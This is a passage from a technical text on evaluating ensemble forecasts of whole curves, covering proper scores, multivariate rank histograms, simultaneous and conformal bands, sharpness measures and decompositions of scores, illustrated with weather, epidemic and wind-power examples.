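The two studies are compatible. Alet and colleagues showed that FGN beat another learned model, while Howard and Barnes showed that their model lost to climatology on one score, the variogram score. Neither study ran the other's test, and FGN could in principle have negative variogram skill against climatology too. The forecasts also differ greatly. FGN predicts global weather up to 15 days ahead, while Howard and Barnes's model predicts eight points up to 12 weeks ahead.

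Together, these experiments show that the training method alone does not determine how well a model forecasts the joint distribution. Howard and Barnes trained their diffusion model on all eight stations jointly and it still scored badly, while FGN did well after pointwise training. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) say in their review *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that training on the CRPS does not by itself guarantee realistic dependence.

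### When the scores disagree

Two proper scores can rank two forecasts differently in the long run only if both forecasts are wrong. Suppose forecast F has the lower average energy score and forecast G has the lower average variogram score. If F were the true distribution, no other forecast could have a lower average variogram score, and if G were, no other forecast could have a lower average energy score. By this argument, the diffusion model and the reference in the sea-level study are both wrong, though not necessarily for the same reason.

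Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, use this idea to check simulated curves of the distance between a car and the one ahead against repeated runs by 11 drivers. They recommend choosing the model's parameters with the energy score and using the variogram score with p = 0.5 as a check. If the two scores lead to clearly different parameters, the model's assumptions about random variation are probably wrong. For example, the model might assume that random accelerations are independent from one moment to the next when real drivers' deviations persist.

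Among the simulation-based criteria that Zhou and colleagues tested, fitting with the energy score gave the best predictions of new data, but the fitted models still had bands that were too narrow and missed persistent disturbances.

Before interpreting a disagreement, an evaluator should check that it is larger than chance would produce. The test should use the score difference for each case and account for the similarity of successive forecasts, for instance with a block bootstrap. With 30 cases, a missing correlation may not noticeably affect either score, so finding no difference in either one provides little evidence about dependence.

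If the difference is real, the marginals should be checked first. When the CRPS and the energy score are poor but the variogram score is good, the forecast probably has a similar bias at all points. When only the variogram score is poor, the cause may be wrong dependence, a wrong spread, or biases that differ between points. Correcting the marginals and scoring again helps distinguish wrong dependence from the other two. If the variogram score stays poor, comparing the forecast with a shuffled version shows whether its dependence is better than none, and the scores of individual pairs of points show where the dependence is wrong.

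Between two flawed forecasts, the better choice for a user is the one that scores better on the quantity the user's decision depends on, even if its energy score is worse. These results are not enough to make that choice.

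## Calibration of an ensemble of curves

Evaluators use rank histograms to find out what kind of error makes a forecast score badly. Meteorologists devised them for single numbers, so applying them to curves requires reducing each curve to one number.

### Rank histograms for a single number

The rank of an outcome is one plus the number of members below it, so an ensemble of M members allows M + 1 ranks. In the earlier example, three members forecast 1, 3 and 8 degrees and the balloon measured 4, so the outcome has rank 3 out of 4. If the outcome equals some of the members, the evaluator picks its place among them at random. After many forecasts, the evaluator plots a histogram of the ranks. If every outcome is a draw from the same distribution as the members, all ranks are equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation.

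The table gives the share of outcomes in each tenth of the ranks, one tenth per column, when the forecast is wrong. The outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the ensemble is very large.

| Forecast distribution | Lowest tenth | Middle tenth | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Half the right standard deviation | 26% | 5% | 26% | U |
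| Twice the right standard deviation | 0.5% | 20% | 0.5% | Dome |
| Mean 0.5 too high | 22% | 9% | 4% | Slopes down to the right |
| Mean 1 too high on half the days, 1 too low on the rest | 20% | 6% | 20% | U |

An ensemble that is too narrow produces a U shape because too many outcomes fall outside it, and one that is too wide produces a dome. A constant bias produces a slope. The U shape in the last row can be misleading, because the spread is right every day and the shape comes entirely from biases of opposite sign. This could happen if a model is too warm in summer and too cold in winter. Evaluators should therefore also draw a separate histogram for each season. Noisy measurements can produce a U shape too.

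A flat histogram is no proof of a good forecast, as the earlier example of the climatological forecaster showed.

### Flat at every point, wrong as curves

If the outcomes come from forecast A of the four-point example but the forecaster issues B, the rank histogram at each of the four points is flat, even though none of the observed curves is possible under B.

Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013) give a less extreme case in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*. They simulated curves over five time points with a correlation of 0.72 between neighbouring values, and an ensemble with a correlation of only 0.61. The ensemble's marginal distributions were exactly right, so no histogram for a single time could reveal the error.

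### From a curve to a rank

A *pre-rank function* turns a curve into one number so that the evaluator can rank the outcome among the ensemble members. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the pre-rank function.
2. Apply it to every member and to the observed curve.
3. Find the rank of the observed curve's number among the members' numbers, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat this for many forecasts and plot the ranks.

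If the observed curve is a draw from the same distribution as the ensemble members, the number the function assigns to it is a draw from the same distribution as theirs, and the rank histogram is flat. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, point out that the function can therefore be almost anything. It may even depend on the other curves, as long as it treats the outcome and the members alike. Rescaling points with different units must also treat them alike, so the scales must come from either past data or the pooled values of the members and the outcome.

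The table applies seven pre-rank functions to four members and an outcome on a four-point grid.

| Curve | Values | Average rank | Band depth | Mean distance to the other curves | Location | Scale | Dependence | Share above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 6.77 | 1.75 | 0.69 | −1.45 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 5.41 | 3.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
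| Member 3 | 4, 3, 6, 7 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 5.72 | 5.00 | 2.50 | −0.73 | 0.50 |
| Member 4 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 5.43 | 4.50 | 1.25 | −0.40 | 0.25 |
| Outcome | 5, 7, 8, 6 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 6.83 | 6.50 | 1.25 | −1.20 | 0.75 |
| Rank of the outcome | | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 3 | 5 |

Calculating the average rank by hand starts with sorting the five values at each point. At point 1 they are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, so the outcome's value of 5 has rank 4. Its ranks at the other points are 5, 5 and 4, so its average rank is 4.5. The members' averages are 1.25, 2.25, 3.5 and 3.5. The outcome's average is the highest of the five, so its final rank is 5. A single rank of 5 doesn't show that the forecasts are too low, but if the outcome had rank 5 in far more than one in five forecasts, they would be.

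### Ranks that compare a curve with the ensemble

The average rank behaves much like the ordinary rank, in that a constant bias gives a sloped histogram, too little spread a U shape and too much spread a dome. It also responds to dependence between the values at different points of a curve. If the values are independent, high ranks at some points cancel low ranks at others, so the average stays near the middle. A strongly dependent curve tends to be high or low everywhere. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues derive formulas for the extreme case in which the observed curve is constant and the members have independent values. With 19 members and five points, the average ranks have a mean of 10.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 for the members and 5.5 for the outcome. The outcome therefore often ranks first or last, and the histogram is U-shaped. Too much dependence in the ensemble gives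 a dome.

A U-shaped average-rank histogram can mean too little spread or too little dependence, and the histograms at individual points help show which. Opposite errors can also cancel, so a forecast that is too warm near the ground and equally too cold higher up may have a flat average-rank histogram, and so may one with too little spread and too much dependence.

The two simulation studies seem to disagree about spread. Allen and colleagues found the average rank insensitive to it, whereas Thorarinsdottir and colleagues got clearly U-shaped and dome-shaped histograms. The likely reason is that Allen and colleagues tested smaller errors, making the standard deviation 8% too small or 12% too large, while Thorarinsdottir and colleagues halved or doubled it.

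*Band depth* measures how central a curve is. Its pre-rank is the number of pairs of curves that enclose the curve's value at a point, averaged over all points. In the table, the outcome has three curves below it and one above at point 1, so three pairs enclose it. At point 2 it is the highest, so no pair does. With m curves in the pool, the count at a point is (rank − 1)(m − rank).

Band depth gives outlying curves low ranks, so too many low ranks mean that the ensemble is too narrow or biased, and too many high ranks mean that it is too wide. Band depth does not show the direction of a bias, because a curve that is too high and one that is too low are equally outlying. As with the average rank, the histogram is U-shaped when the forecast has too little dependence between points on the curve and dome-shaped when it has too much. But the two histograms differed in one simulation, where the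 forecast had too little correlation between nearby points and too much between distant ones. The average-rank histogram had a slight dome and the band-depth histogram a slight U, which suggests that the average rank responds more to the correlation between distant points and band depth more to that between nearby ones.

The energy score offers another measure of centrality, the mean distance from one curve to the others. Knüppel and co-authors proposed using scores as pre-ranks in 2022, and the resulting tests detect errors well. But Allen and colleagues found that almost every kind of error produced a histogram of nearly the same shape, with too many high ranks, so evaluators can tell from it that something is wrong but not what. Part of the cause is that, if the evaluator scores each member against an ensemble that already contains it, the member's mean distance includes a zero for its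 distance from itself, while the outcome's does not. Even a calibrated ensemble then gets a slightly sloped histogram. Allen and colleagues suggest treating the outcome as an extra member, as in the table above.

An older method by Gneiting and co-authors counts the curves that lie at or below a given curve at every point. This works when each curve has only two or three values but fails for long curves, which nearly always cross. Almost all curves then have the same count, the evaluator breaks the ties at random, and the histogram is flat whatever the forecast. With 15 points, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues obtained a nearly flat histogram from an ensemble with half the correct standard deviation.

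### Ranks of a single feature

Allen and colleagues prefer pre-ranks that depend on one curve alone, because each then checks an aspect of the forecast that the evaluator can name. They propose three for general use. The location pre-rank is the mean of the curve's values. The scale pre-rank is the variance of the values along the curve. The dependence pre-rank compares points a fixed number of steps apart, called the lag h:

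−γ(h)/s², where γ(h) = (1/(2(d − h))) Σ (yⱼ − yⱼ₊ₕ)².

Here d is the number of points, s² is the curve's variance along its length and γ(h) is its empirical variogram. For the outcome in the table, the steps between neighbouring points are 2, 1 and −2, so γ(1) = 9/6 = 1.5, and dividing by s² = 1.25 gives 1.2. The minus sign makes smoother curves rank higher.

Allen and colleagues tested these functions on normally distributed curves with ten points, using 20 members and 10,000 forecasts for each type of error. The next table shows the shape each error produces, with the average rank and band depth for comparison.

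| Error in the forecast | Average rank | Band depth | Location | Scale | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low everywhere | Many high ranks | Many low ranks | Many high ranks | Flat | Flat |
| Too little spread | U | Many low ranks | Slight U | Many high ranks | Flat |
| Too much spread | Dome | Many high ranks | Slight dome | Many low ranks | Flat |
| Too little dependence | U | U | Slight U | Many low ranks | Many high ranks |
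| Too much dependence | Dome | Dome | Slight dome | Many high ranks | Many low ranks |

The scale pre-rank cannot separate spread from dependence, because strongly dependent values lie close together and have a small variance along the curve. The dependence pre-rank avoids this by dividing by the variance, but it measures dependence only at the chosen lag and, like the variogram score, does not distinguish a rise from a fall. It is also undefined for flat curves, such as the members of A, because their variance is zero.

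Like the average rank, the location pre-rank does not reveal biases that cancel along the curve. It depends most on the points with the largest variance, whereas the average rank treats all points equally because it uses only the order of the values at each point.

Evaluators can rank the share of points above a threshold in the same way. *Beyond univariate calibration* (Jacobson, Kleiber and colleagues, 2020) studied this histogram for rainfall maps, where the share is the fraction of a region with heavy rain. The histogram responds to dependence because strongly dependent values tend to cross a threshold together. In the four-point example, all or none of A's points are above 0, while half of B's always are. If A is true and the forecaster issues B, every outcome gets the highest or lowest rank, so the histogram is as U-shaped as possible. The paper found that the histogram can detect errors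 in spatial structure too small to see on a map.

The share of points above the threshold does not show where the exceedances occur or by how much the curve exceeds the threshold. Allen and colleagues found that it was sensitive to wrong correlations but not to wrong variances in simulated maps with a threshold one standard deviation above the mean. When the threshold is high, there are also many days on which neither the outcome nor any ensemble member exceeds it at any point. Jacobson and colleagues discard these cases. Their rule treats the outcome and the members alike, so it does not create the forecaster's dilemma, whereas discarding every case with a dry outcome would.

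### Temperature curves for Berlin

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues applied these checks to 50-member ECMWF forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport on 823 days between October 2010 and December 2012. Each curve gave the temperature at 12 times, from 6 to 72 hours ahead. The raw ensemble was too cold and too narrow at every time. The researchers corrected each time separately by removing the average error and building new members from the errors of the previous 50 days. The histograms for individual times were then nearly flat.

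They then linked the 12 times in three ways. With independent errors, the average-rank histogram was U-shaped and the band-depth histogram had too many low ranks, which revealed the missing dependence between times. They also rearranged the corrected values into the rank order of the raw members, as Schoenach and colleagues did for temperature profiles. This removed most of the problem, but the observed curves were still somewhat too outlying. Drawing all 12 errors together from a normal distribution with the covariance of past errors gave nearly flat histograms. All three ensembles had similar marginal distributions, so their histograms for individual times would have looked nearly the same.

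### Chance and repeated checks

Even a calibrated ensemble gives an uneven histogram. With 823 days and 51 possible ranks, each bar would contain about 16 outcomes on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Evaluators can merge neighbouring ranks to reduce this relative variation, or test whether the departure from flatness is larger than chance would produce.

An ordinary test requires a fixed number of forecasts, but a weather service checks its forecasts continually. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend *e-values*, which measure evidence against calibration as it accumulates. Before each outcome, the evaluator uses the earlier ranks to estimate the probability p(r) of each rank r. When rank r occurs, the evaluator multiplies the evidence so far by (M + 1)p(r). With 20 members, a rank that has been occurring 10% of the time multiplies the evidence by 2.1, and one that has been occurring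 2% of the time multiplies it by 0.42.

If the ensemble is calibrated, this factor averages 1, and the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop and reject calibration as soon as the product reaches 20. When checking five pre-ranks at once, raising the limit to 100 keeps the probability of any false alarm to at most 5%. Forecasts several days ahead need extra care because their periods overlap, which makes successive ranks dependent. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give this dependence as a reason for caution with all formal tests of rank histograms.

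### Improving one rank at the expense of another

If a forecast is wrong, improving it on one pre-rank can make it worse on another. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) gives a recent example with two-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 129 German stations. The method first corrects the marginal distribution at each station. It then arranges the corrected values into members using a template, which determines which member gets the lowest value at each station, which gets the second-lowest, and so on. The initial template comes from past observations. The method swaps two entries at a time and keeps a swap if it improves the energy and variogram scores on past forecasts. The swaps don't change the marginals, so forecasts from different templates differ only in dependence.

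One version also penalised uneven average-rank and band-depth histograms. Lakatos measured unevenness by summing the absolute differences between each rank's observed frequency and 1/51. The penalty reduced this index by 43% for the average rank and substantially for band depth, but the index rose for energy ranks.

The trade-off did not appear everywhere. For temperature at 69 stations, the penalised template had a lower index than the template optimised on scores alone on all four pre-ranks examined, including the dependence rank. When the templates were updated daily and the unpenalised one came from the raw ensemble, the penalty improved calibration on two pre-ranks and worsened it on the other two. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because even a perfectly calibrated forecast would have an index of about 0.34, not zero, over the roughly 270 days of the test.

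A forecast with the true joint distribution has a flat rank histogram for every pre-rank. If one forecast is better calibrated on one pre-rank and another forecast on a different one, and sampling noise doesn't explain the difference, then none of the forecasts compared has the right joint distribution. The same is true if proper scores persistently disagree about which forecast is best.

### Training a model to be calibrated

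A model trained on a strictly proper score can still be miscalibrated, because it may be unable to represent the true distribution or may have too little data to learn it. Desobry, Zhalieva and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization*, trained neural networks with the logarithmic score on 18 data sets, each with 2 to 16 outcomes per case. For most of the data sets, the forecasts were miscalibrated on several pre-ranks.

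They then added a penalty to the training objective:

average score + λ × average of |α − F(α)| over levels α between 0 and 1.

For each training case, the method samples outcomes from the model and records the share whose pre-rank is no larger than that of the real outcome. F(α) is the fraction of cases in which this share is at most α. For a calibrated model, F(α) = α. The weight λ sets how much the calibration penalty counts relative to the score. Because the share changes in jumps as the model changes, the method replaces it with a smooth approximation that the training algorithm can use. The penalty improved calibration for the pre-ranks tested, without reducing accuracy.

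In *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization*, Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues (2026) extend this approach with a new pre-rank. It is a weighted sum of a curve's values, with weights given by the direction in which the forecast varies most (the first principal component). For forecast B, this direction is the zigzag (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. B's members get the values 2 and −2, and every outcome drawn from A gets 0, so all the outcomes rank in the middle. In simulations, this pre-rank detected every error that Laajil and colleagues introduced, including changes in dependence that other pre-ranks missed.

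With a small ensemble of long curves, a principal component computed from the members alone maximises their variance and so makes the outcome look too central. Computing the direction from past data, or from the members and the outcome together, avoids this. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the evaluator has to fix it by a rule. Otherwise a constant bias could push the outcome's rank up in one case and down in the next. If a model was trained with a penalty on miscalibration in this pre-rank, the pre-rank's histogram is no longer an independent check, and an evaluator learns more from new data and from pre-ranks that the training did not use.

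### Bands for the whole curve

Many users see an ensemble as a shaded band. A 90% band usually contains 90% of outcomes at each point separately, but users may assume it will contain the whole curve nine times out of ten. If a curve has 20 independent points, the band contains all of them with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the points move together perfectly, the probability is 90%. Most real curves fall between these two cases.

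A *simultaneous band* should contain the whole curve with the stated probability. For 20 independent normal values, it has to extend 2.79 standard deviations on either side of the mean, compared with 1.64 for a pointwise band. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe how to build one from an ensemble without assuming anything about the dependence:

1. At each point k, compute the members' mean mₖ and standard deviation sₖ.
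2. For each member x, find its largest standardised deviation, the maximum over k of |xₖ − mₖ|/sₖ.
3. Let c be the value that 90% of these maxima do not exceed.
4. Draw the band from mₖ − c·sₖ to mₖ + c·sₖ at every point.

Suppose ten members have largest deviations of 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3 and 3.0. Then c is 2.3, and the band contains nine of the ten members from end to end. The value of c adjusts automatically to the dependence between points on the curves. For a large ensemble of normally distributed curves with 20 points, c is near 1.64 if the points move together and near 2.79 if they are independent. The median and the median absolute deviation can replace the mean and standard deviation if a few members are extreme. Points where all members agree, such as solar output at night, have to be left out because their standard deviation is zero.

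The band describes the ensemble, so it contains 90% of real curves only if the ensemble is calibrated. To check this, the evaluator counts how often the entire observed curve lies inside the band. This tests only one property of the forecast. For example, if outcomes come from A and the forecaster issues B, the band runs from −1 to 1 at each point and contains every outcome, although B's dependence between points is completely wrong.

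### Envelopes of the most central curves

Pointwise bands also understate the peaks of epidemic curves because they take quantiles separately for each day. To fix this, Juul and colleagues rank whole curves by how central they are and shade the region spanned by the most central half.

The basic ranking method repeatedly draws a random group of curves (50 of the 500 in the Danish example) and finds the group's envelope, the area between its lowest and highest values on each day. Every curve that stays inside the envelope on every day gets a point. After 100 draws, the curves with the most points are the most central. A variant gives partial credit for each day inside the envelope and can give less weight to later days, for instance by halving the credit every week. Another variant ranks the curves by peak height alone, treating the curve with the median peak as the most central.

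The shaded region contains at least half of the curves in full, including their peaks. On the fictional island where only the arrival date of the virus was uncertain, it would correctly reach above 4,000 cases. But its upper edge would stay at that height across most of the possible peak dates, which a reader could mistake for a long epidemic. Juul and colleagues therefore also compute the probabilities of specific scenarios by counting the curves that match them. In the Danish worst case, fewer than 1% of the curves had at least 400 new patients every day for 40 days in a row. Ranking whole curves corrects only the summary of an ensemble, so any wrong assumptions behind the ensemble remain.

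Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski (2026), in *Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions*, tested how often such envelopes contain the actual renewable power curves. At 6 am, noon and 6 pm, they updated forecasts for the rest of the day in five-minute steps, using data for 187 wind sites on a synthetic model of the Texas grid. For each forecast, they took 150 past curves from similar days and nearby sites and blended them with the previous day's forecast.

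In one study, researchers ranked the ensemble's curves by band depth and drew the envelope of the most central ones. Because depth measures centrality, not probability, the envelope of the deepest 90% of curves does not necessarily have 90% coverage. The researchers therefore used ten sites to choose what share of curves to include, and tested the result on ten others.

| Band with a nominal level of 90% | Share of days on which it contained the whole curve |
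|---|---|
| Pointwise quantiles | 28–51% |
| Envelope of the curves closest to the average curve, share tuned | 68–82% |
| Band-depth envelope, share tuned | 74–88% |

The pointwise bands contained about 90% of individual values. At 6 am, 216 values remained in the day, and the band contained all of them on 28% of occasions, about as often as it would contain 12 independent values. The tuned envelopes contained the whole remaining curve much more often, though none reached 90% and their average interval score was slightly worse. The tuning had already included all 150 curves, so the envelopes could not get any wider. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski point out that the past curves were also not always well centred on the day's actual curve.

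The size of the ensemble probably contributed too. If the outcome and the 150 members come from the same distribution, the outcome lies outside the members' range at any one time with a probability of 2 in 151. Over 12 independent values, it would leave the range at least once on about 15% of days, so even a calibrated ensemble of this size would fall short of 90%.

### Adjusting a band with past outcomes

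A band based on standardised deviations can extend beyond every member, so past errors can determine its width. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend a conformal method, which needs a set of past forecasts and outcomes not used to build the model. For each of these n cases, the evaluator computes the largest standardised deviation of the observed curve from its forecast. The value c is the k-th smallest of these deviations, where k is (n + 1) × 0.9 rounded up. With 99 past curves, c is the 90th smallest.

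The method works because the new curve's deviation is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 deviations. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with probability at least 90%, no matter how poor the forecasting model is. A 90% band needs at least nine past curves, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of past curves. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of past curves. With 99 past curves, the true coverage of a particular band typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

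The argument assumes that the past cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Seasons, trends, changes to the forecasting model and forecasts for overlapping periods all break this assumption. A band calibrated on summer output may be too narrow in winter, and one calibrated on the first wave of an epidemic may fail in the second. Even when the assumption holds, the 90% coverage is an average over all situations, so the band may contain the curve too often in calm weather and too rarely in storms. The adjustment changes only the width of the band, not the ensemble members, so event probabilities computed from the members are no more accurate than before.

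Claims about coverage need a close reading, because some methods don't guarantee that the band contains the whole curve. Ma, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2024), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction*, calibrate the forecasts of neural operators with held-out functions and count a function as covered if a chosen share of its points lies inside the band. In a test on the air pressure over car surfaces, this share was 96%, and the target was to cover 98% of the cars. Their method covered 98.2%, compared with 94.6% for a Laplace approximation and 18.9% for dropout. Under this definition, a band can miss four points out of 100 on every car and still meet its target. This may be enough for a car designer interested in the typical error, but a dam manager who needs the river to stay within limits all week would need a band that contains the whole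 curve.

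## Sharpness and its place in the score

An ensemble of 51 identical curves is as sharp as a forecast can be, even if that curve has no chance of occurring. Sharpness therefore counts in a forecast's favour only after it has passed calibration checks. Several measures of sharpness exist for curves, and they often give conflicting results. Every proper score also has its own measure of sharpness.

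### Sharp and wrong

Besides the ideal and climatological forecasters, Gneiting and colleagues describe a sign-biased forecaster, who knows each day's mean μ but issues a normal distribution with mean −μ and variance 1. This forecaster's central 90% intervals are as narrow as the ideal forecaster's but contain only 54% of the outcomes. The average CRPS is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 1.39 for the sign-biased one. The climatological forecaster, whose intervals are much wider, gets 0.80, so a calibrated forecast can score better than a sharper one that is miscalibrated.

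*Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) points out that when two forecasts are both calibrated, any difference in sharpness comes only from the information they are based on. This argument needs a stricter definition of calibration than a flat rank histogram. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) gives a counterexample in which the outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1. The forecaster gives probability one half to values below 0.25 on odd days and to values below 0.75 on even days. The two errors cancel, so the rank histogram is flat. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is −0.14 for these forecasts and 0 for the true distribution, which makes the forecaster look sharper than someone who knows the truth. Variance gives the opposite ranking, at 0.089 for the forecasts and 0.083 for the true distribution.

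*Auto-calibration* excludes such cases by requiring that, among all occasions with the same forecast, the outcomes follow the forecast distribution. This forecaster fails because on odd days only a quarter of the outcomes are below 0.25, rather than the half that was forecast.

### Measures for an ensemble of curves

*A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) reviews the usual measures of sharpness and adds one based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. The table shows six measures for forecasts A and B and for a third forecast, whose value at each of the four points is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, giving 16 equally likely curves.

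| Measure | Formula | A | B | Independent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean width of pointwise 90% intervals | (1/d) Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Area of a simultaneous band | Σ 2c·sᵢ | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Mean distance between members | (1/m²) ΣΣ ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.68 |
| Determinant sharpness | (det C)^(1/(2d)) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Volume of the convex hull | Smallest convex region containing all members | 0 | 0 | 16 |
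| Gini-based measure (higher is sharper) | Σ p₍ⱼ₎(2j − n − 1)/(n − 1) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |

d is the number of points, m is the number of members, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the interval at point i. The members have standard deviation sᵢ at point i and covariance matrix C. The factor c widens the band until it holds the required share of whole curves. In the last row, p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest probability among the n = 16 possible curves.

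A and B are equally sharp on every measure, because reversing the signs at points 2 and 4 turns A into B without changing any widths, distances, volumes or probabilities. Sharpness measures therefore cannot show which forecast has plausible curves. The mean distance between members reflects the strength of the dependence, since it is smaller for A and B than for independent values, but not whether the dependence is right.

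Interval widths are easy to explain because they are in the same units as the curve, but their average does not show how much they vary from case to case, so Gneiting and colleagues recommend box plots. A more serious fault of the average, which Syrjänen attributes to a 2026 result by A. I. Jordan, is that better information can increase it. Suppose a river stays at its normal level with probability 92% and ends up 10 centimetres above or below it with probability 4% each. A forecaster who knows only this has a central 90% interval of width 0. On half of the days, a second forecaster can tell that the river will stay at its normal level, and on the other half correctly gives each departure a probability of 8%. The second forecaster's intervals are 0 and 20 centimetres wide, or 10 on average.

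The area of a simultaneous band describes the whole curve, but uncertainty about timing can inflate it, as on the fictional island where only the epidemic's arrival date was unknown. The mean distance between members works for any number of points and members, but the most variable points dominate it, so it needs the same weights or rescaling as the energy score.

Determinant sharpness is the geometric mean of the standard deviations along d perpendicular directions, so it is zero if any of them is zero. An ensemble with no more members than points, such as 51 members on 137 levels, therefore gets zero however widely the members differ. So does any ensemble of solar curves that includes the night hours, when every member is zero. The convex hull also has no volume unless there are more members than points. A box around the members doesn't need that many members, but it depends only on the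 most extreme values at each point.

Syrjänen's Gini-based measure is 0 when all possible outcomes are equally likely and 1 when one outcome is certain. It does not depend on how far apart the likely outcomes are. If the possible outcomes are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities (0.1, 0, 0, 0.9) get a value of 0.93 and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) get 0.67, although the first forecast has a variance of 0.81 and the second 0.25. The measure can therefore add information to one based on distance. Among five-day forecasts of two wind components, Syrjänen found two with about the same determinant sharpness but Gini-based values of 0.81 and 0.94. These are the values for probability spread evenly over about five squares and under two squares, respectively, of 10 by 10 metres per second.

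The Gini-based measure has practical problems for long curves. It requires a bounded range of outcomes, and its value depends on that range. It also requires a probability density, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen curves. Its values approach 1 as the number of points grows. For example, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over half of the range at each of 24 hours gets 0.99999994. Syrjänen rescales these values with (1 − S)^(1/d), which gives one half here, but the result is an average over the points and doesn't show differences between them.

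### The entropy of a score

Pic and colleagues suggest measuring sharpness with the *entropy* of a proper score, which is its expected value when the forecast is true:

H(F) = S(F, F).

A forecast is sharper when its entropy is smaller. Shannon entropy is the special case for the logarithmic score. Other scores give quite different measures of sharpness, as the table shows for the same three forecasts. The squared error and the CRPS are summed over the four points.

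| Score | Entropy | A | B | Independent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the ensemble mean | Variance | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CRPS | ½ E\|X − X′\| | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Energy score | ½ E‖X − X′‖ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | Σ wᵢⱼ Var(\|Xᵢ − Xⱼ\|^p) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If a score is insensitive to some feature of a forecast, its entropy is too. The variogram score gives A an entropy of 0 because the differences between A's points are certain, even though the level of the curve is uncertain.

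Better information never increases the average entropy. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the entropy of a proper score is concave, so the entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the average entropy of its parts. In the river example, the CRPS entropy is 0.77 for the forecaster who knows only the long-run probabilities and 0.74 on average for the better informed one, so the entropy ranks them correctly, unlike the interval width.

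If a forecast is auto-calibrated, its expected score is its average entropy. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) concludes that, among such forecasts, minimising the score is the same as maximising sharpness, provided that the evaluator measures sharpness with that score's entropy. The rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration therefore describes what a proper score already does.

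### Splitting the average score

If a forecast is not calibrated, its average score has three parts. For the Brier score, the evaluator groups the cases by forecast probability. Let group k contain a share fₖ of the cases, with forecast probability pₖ and observed frequency oₖ, and let ō be the overall frequency. Then

average Brier score = Σ fₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ fₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The three terms are *miscalibration*, *discrimination* and *uncertainty*. Suppose a forecaster gives an overnight inversion a probability of 80% on ten nights and 20% on another ten. Inversions form on six of the first ten nights and two of the second ten, so the observed frequency ō is 0.4.

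| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | ½(0.8 − 0.6)² + ½(0.2 − 0.2)² | 0.02 |
| Discrimination | ½(0.6 − 0.4)² + ½(0.2 − 0.4)² | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Average Brier score | 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 | 0.22 |

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency, here 40%, and it doesn't depend on the forecast. Replacing every 80% with 60% would remove the miscalibration and improve the score to 0.20. Improving it further would need better information about which nights have inversions. A calibrated forecaster with a discrimination of 0.02 would also score 0.22, but relabelling the probabilities would not help that forecaster. Skill relative to the overall frequency is discrimination minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty, which is 8% in this example.

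Some authors combine the last two terms into *refinement*, which is 0.20 here and equals the average entropy of the corrected forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the split into calibration and refinement from the Brier score to all proper scores.

Waghmare and Ziegel give the general version of the three-part split. Let Q_F be the distribution of the outcomes on occasions with forecast F, and let Q be their long-run distribution. With d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q), the expected score is

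E d(F, Q_F) − E d(Q, Q_F) + H(Q).

For the CRPS and other kernel scores, d is proportional to a squared distance between the two distributions. The table shows the split of the CRPS for the three forecasters from the start of this section.

| Forecaster | Average entropy | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.564 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
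| Climatological | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Sign-biased | 0.564 | 0.826 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 1.390 |

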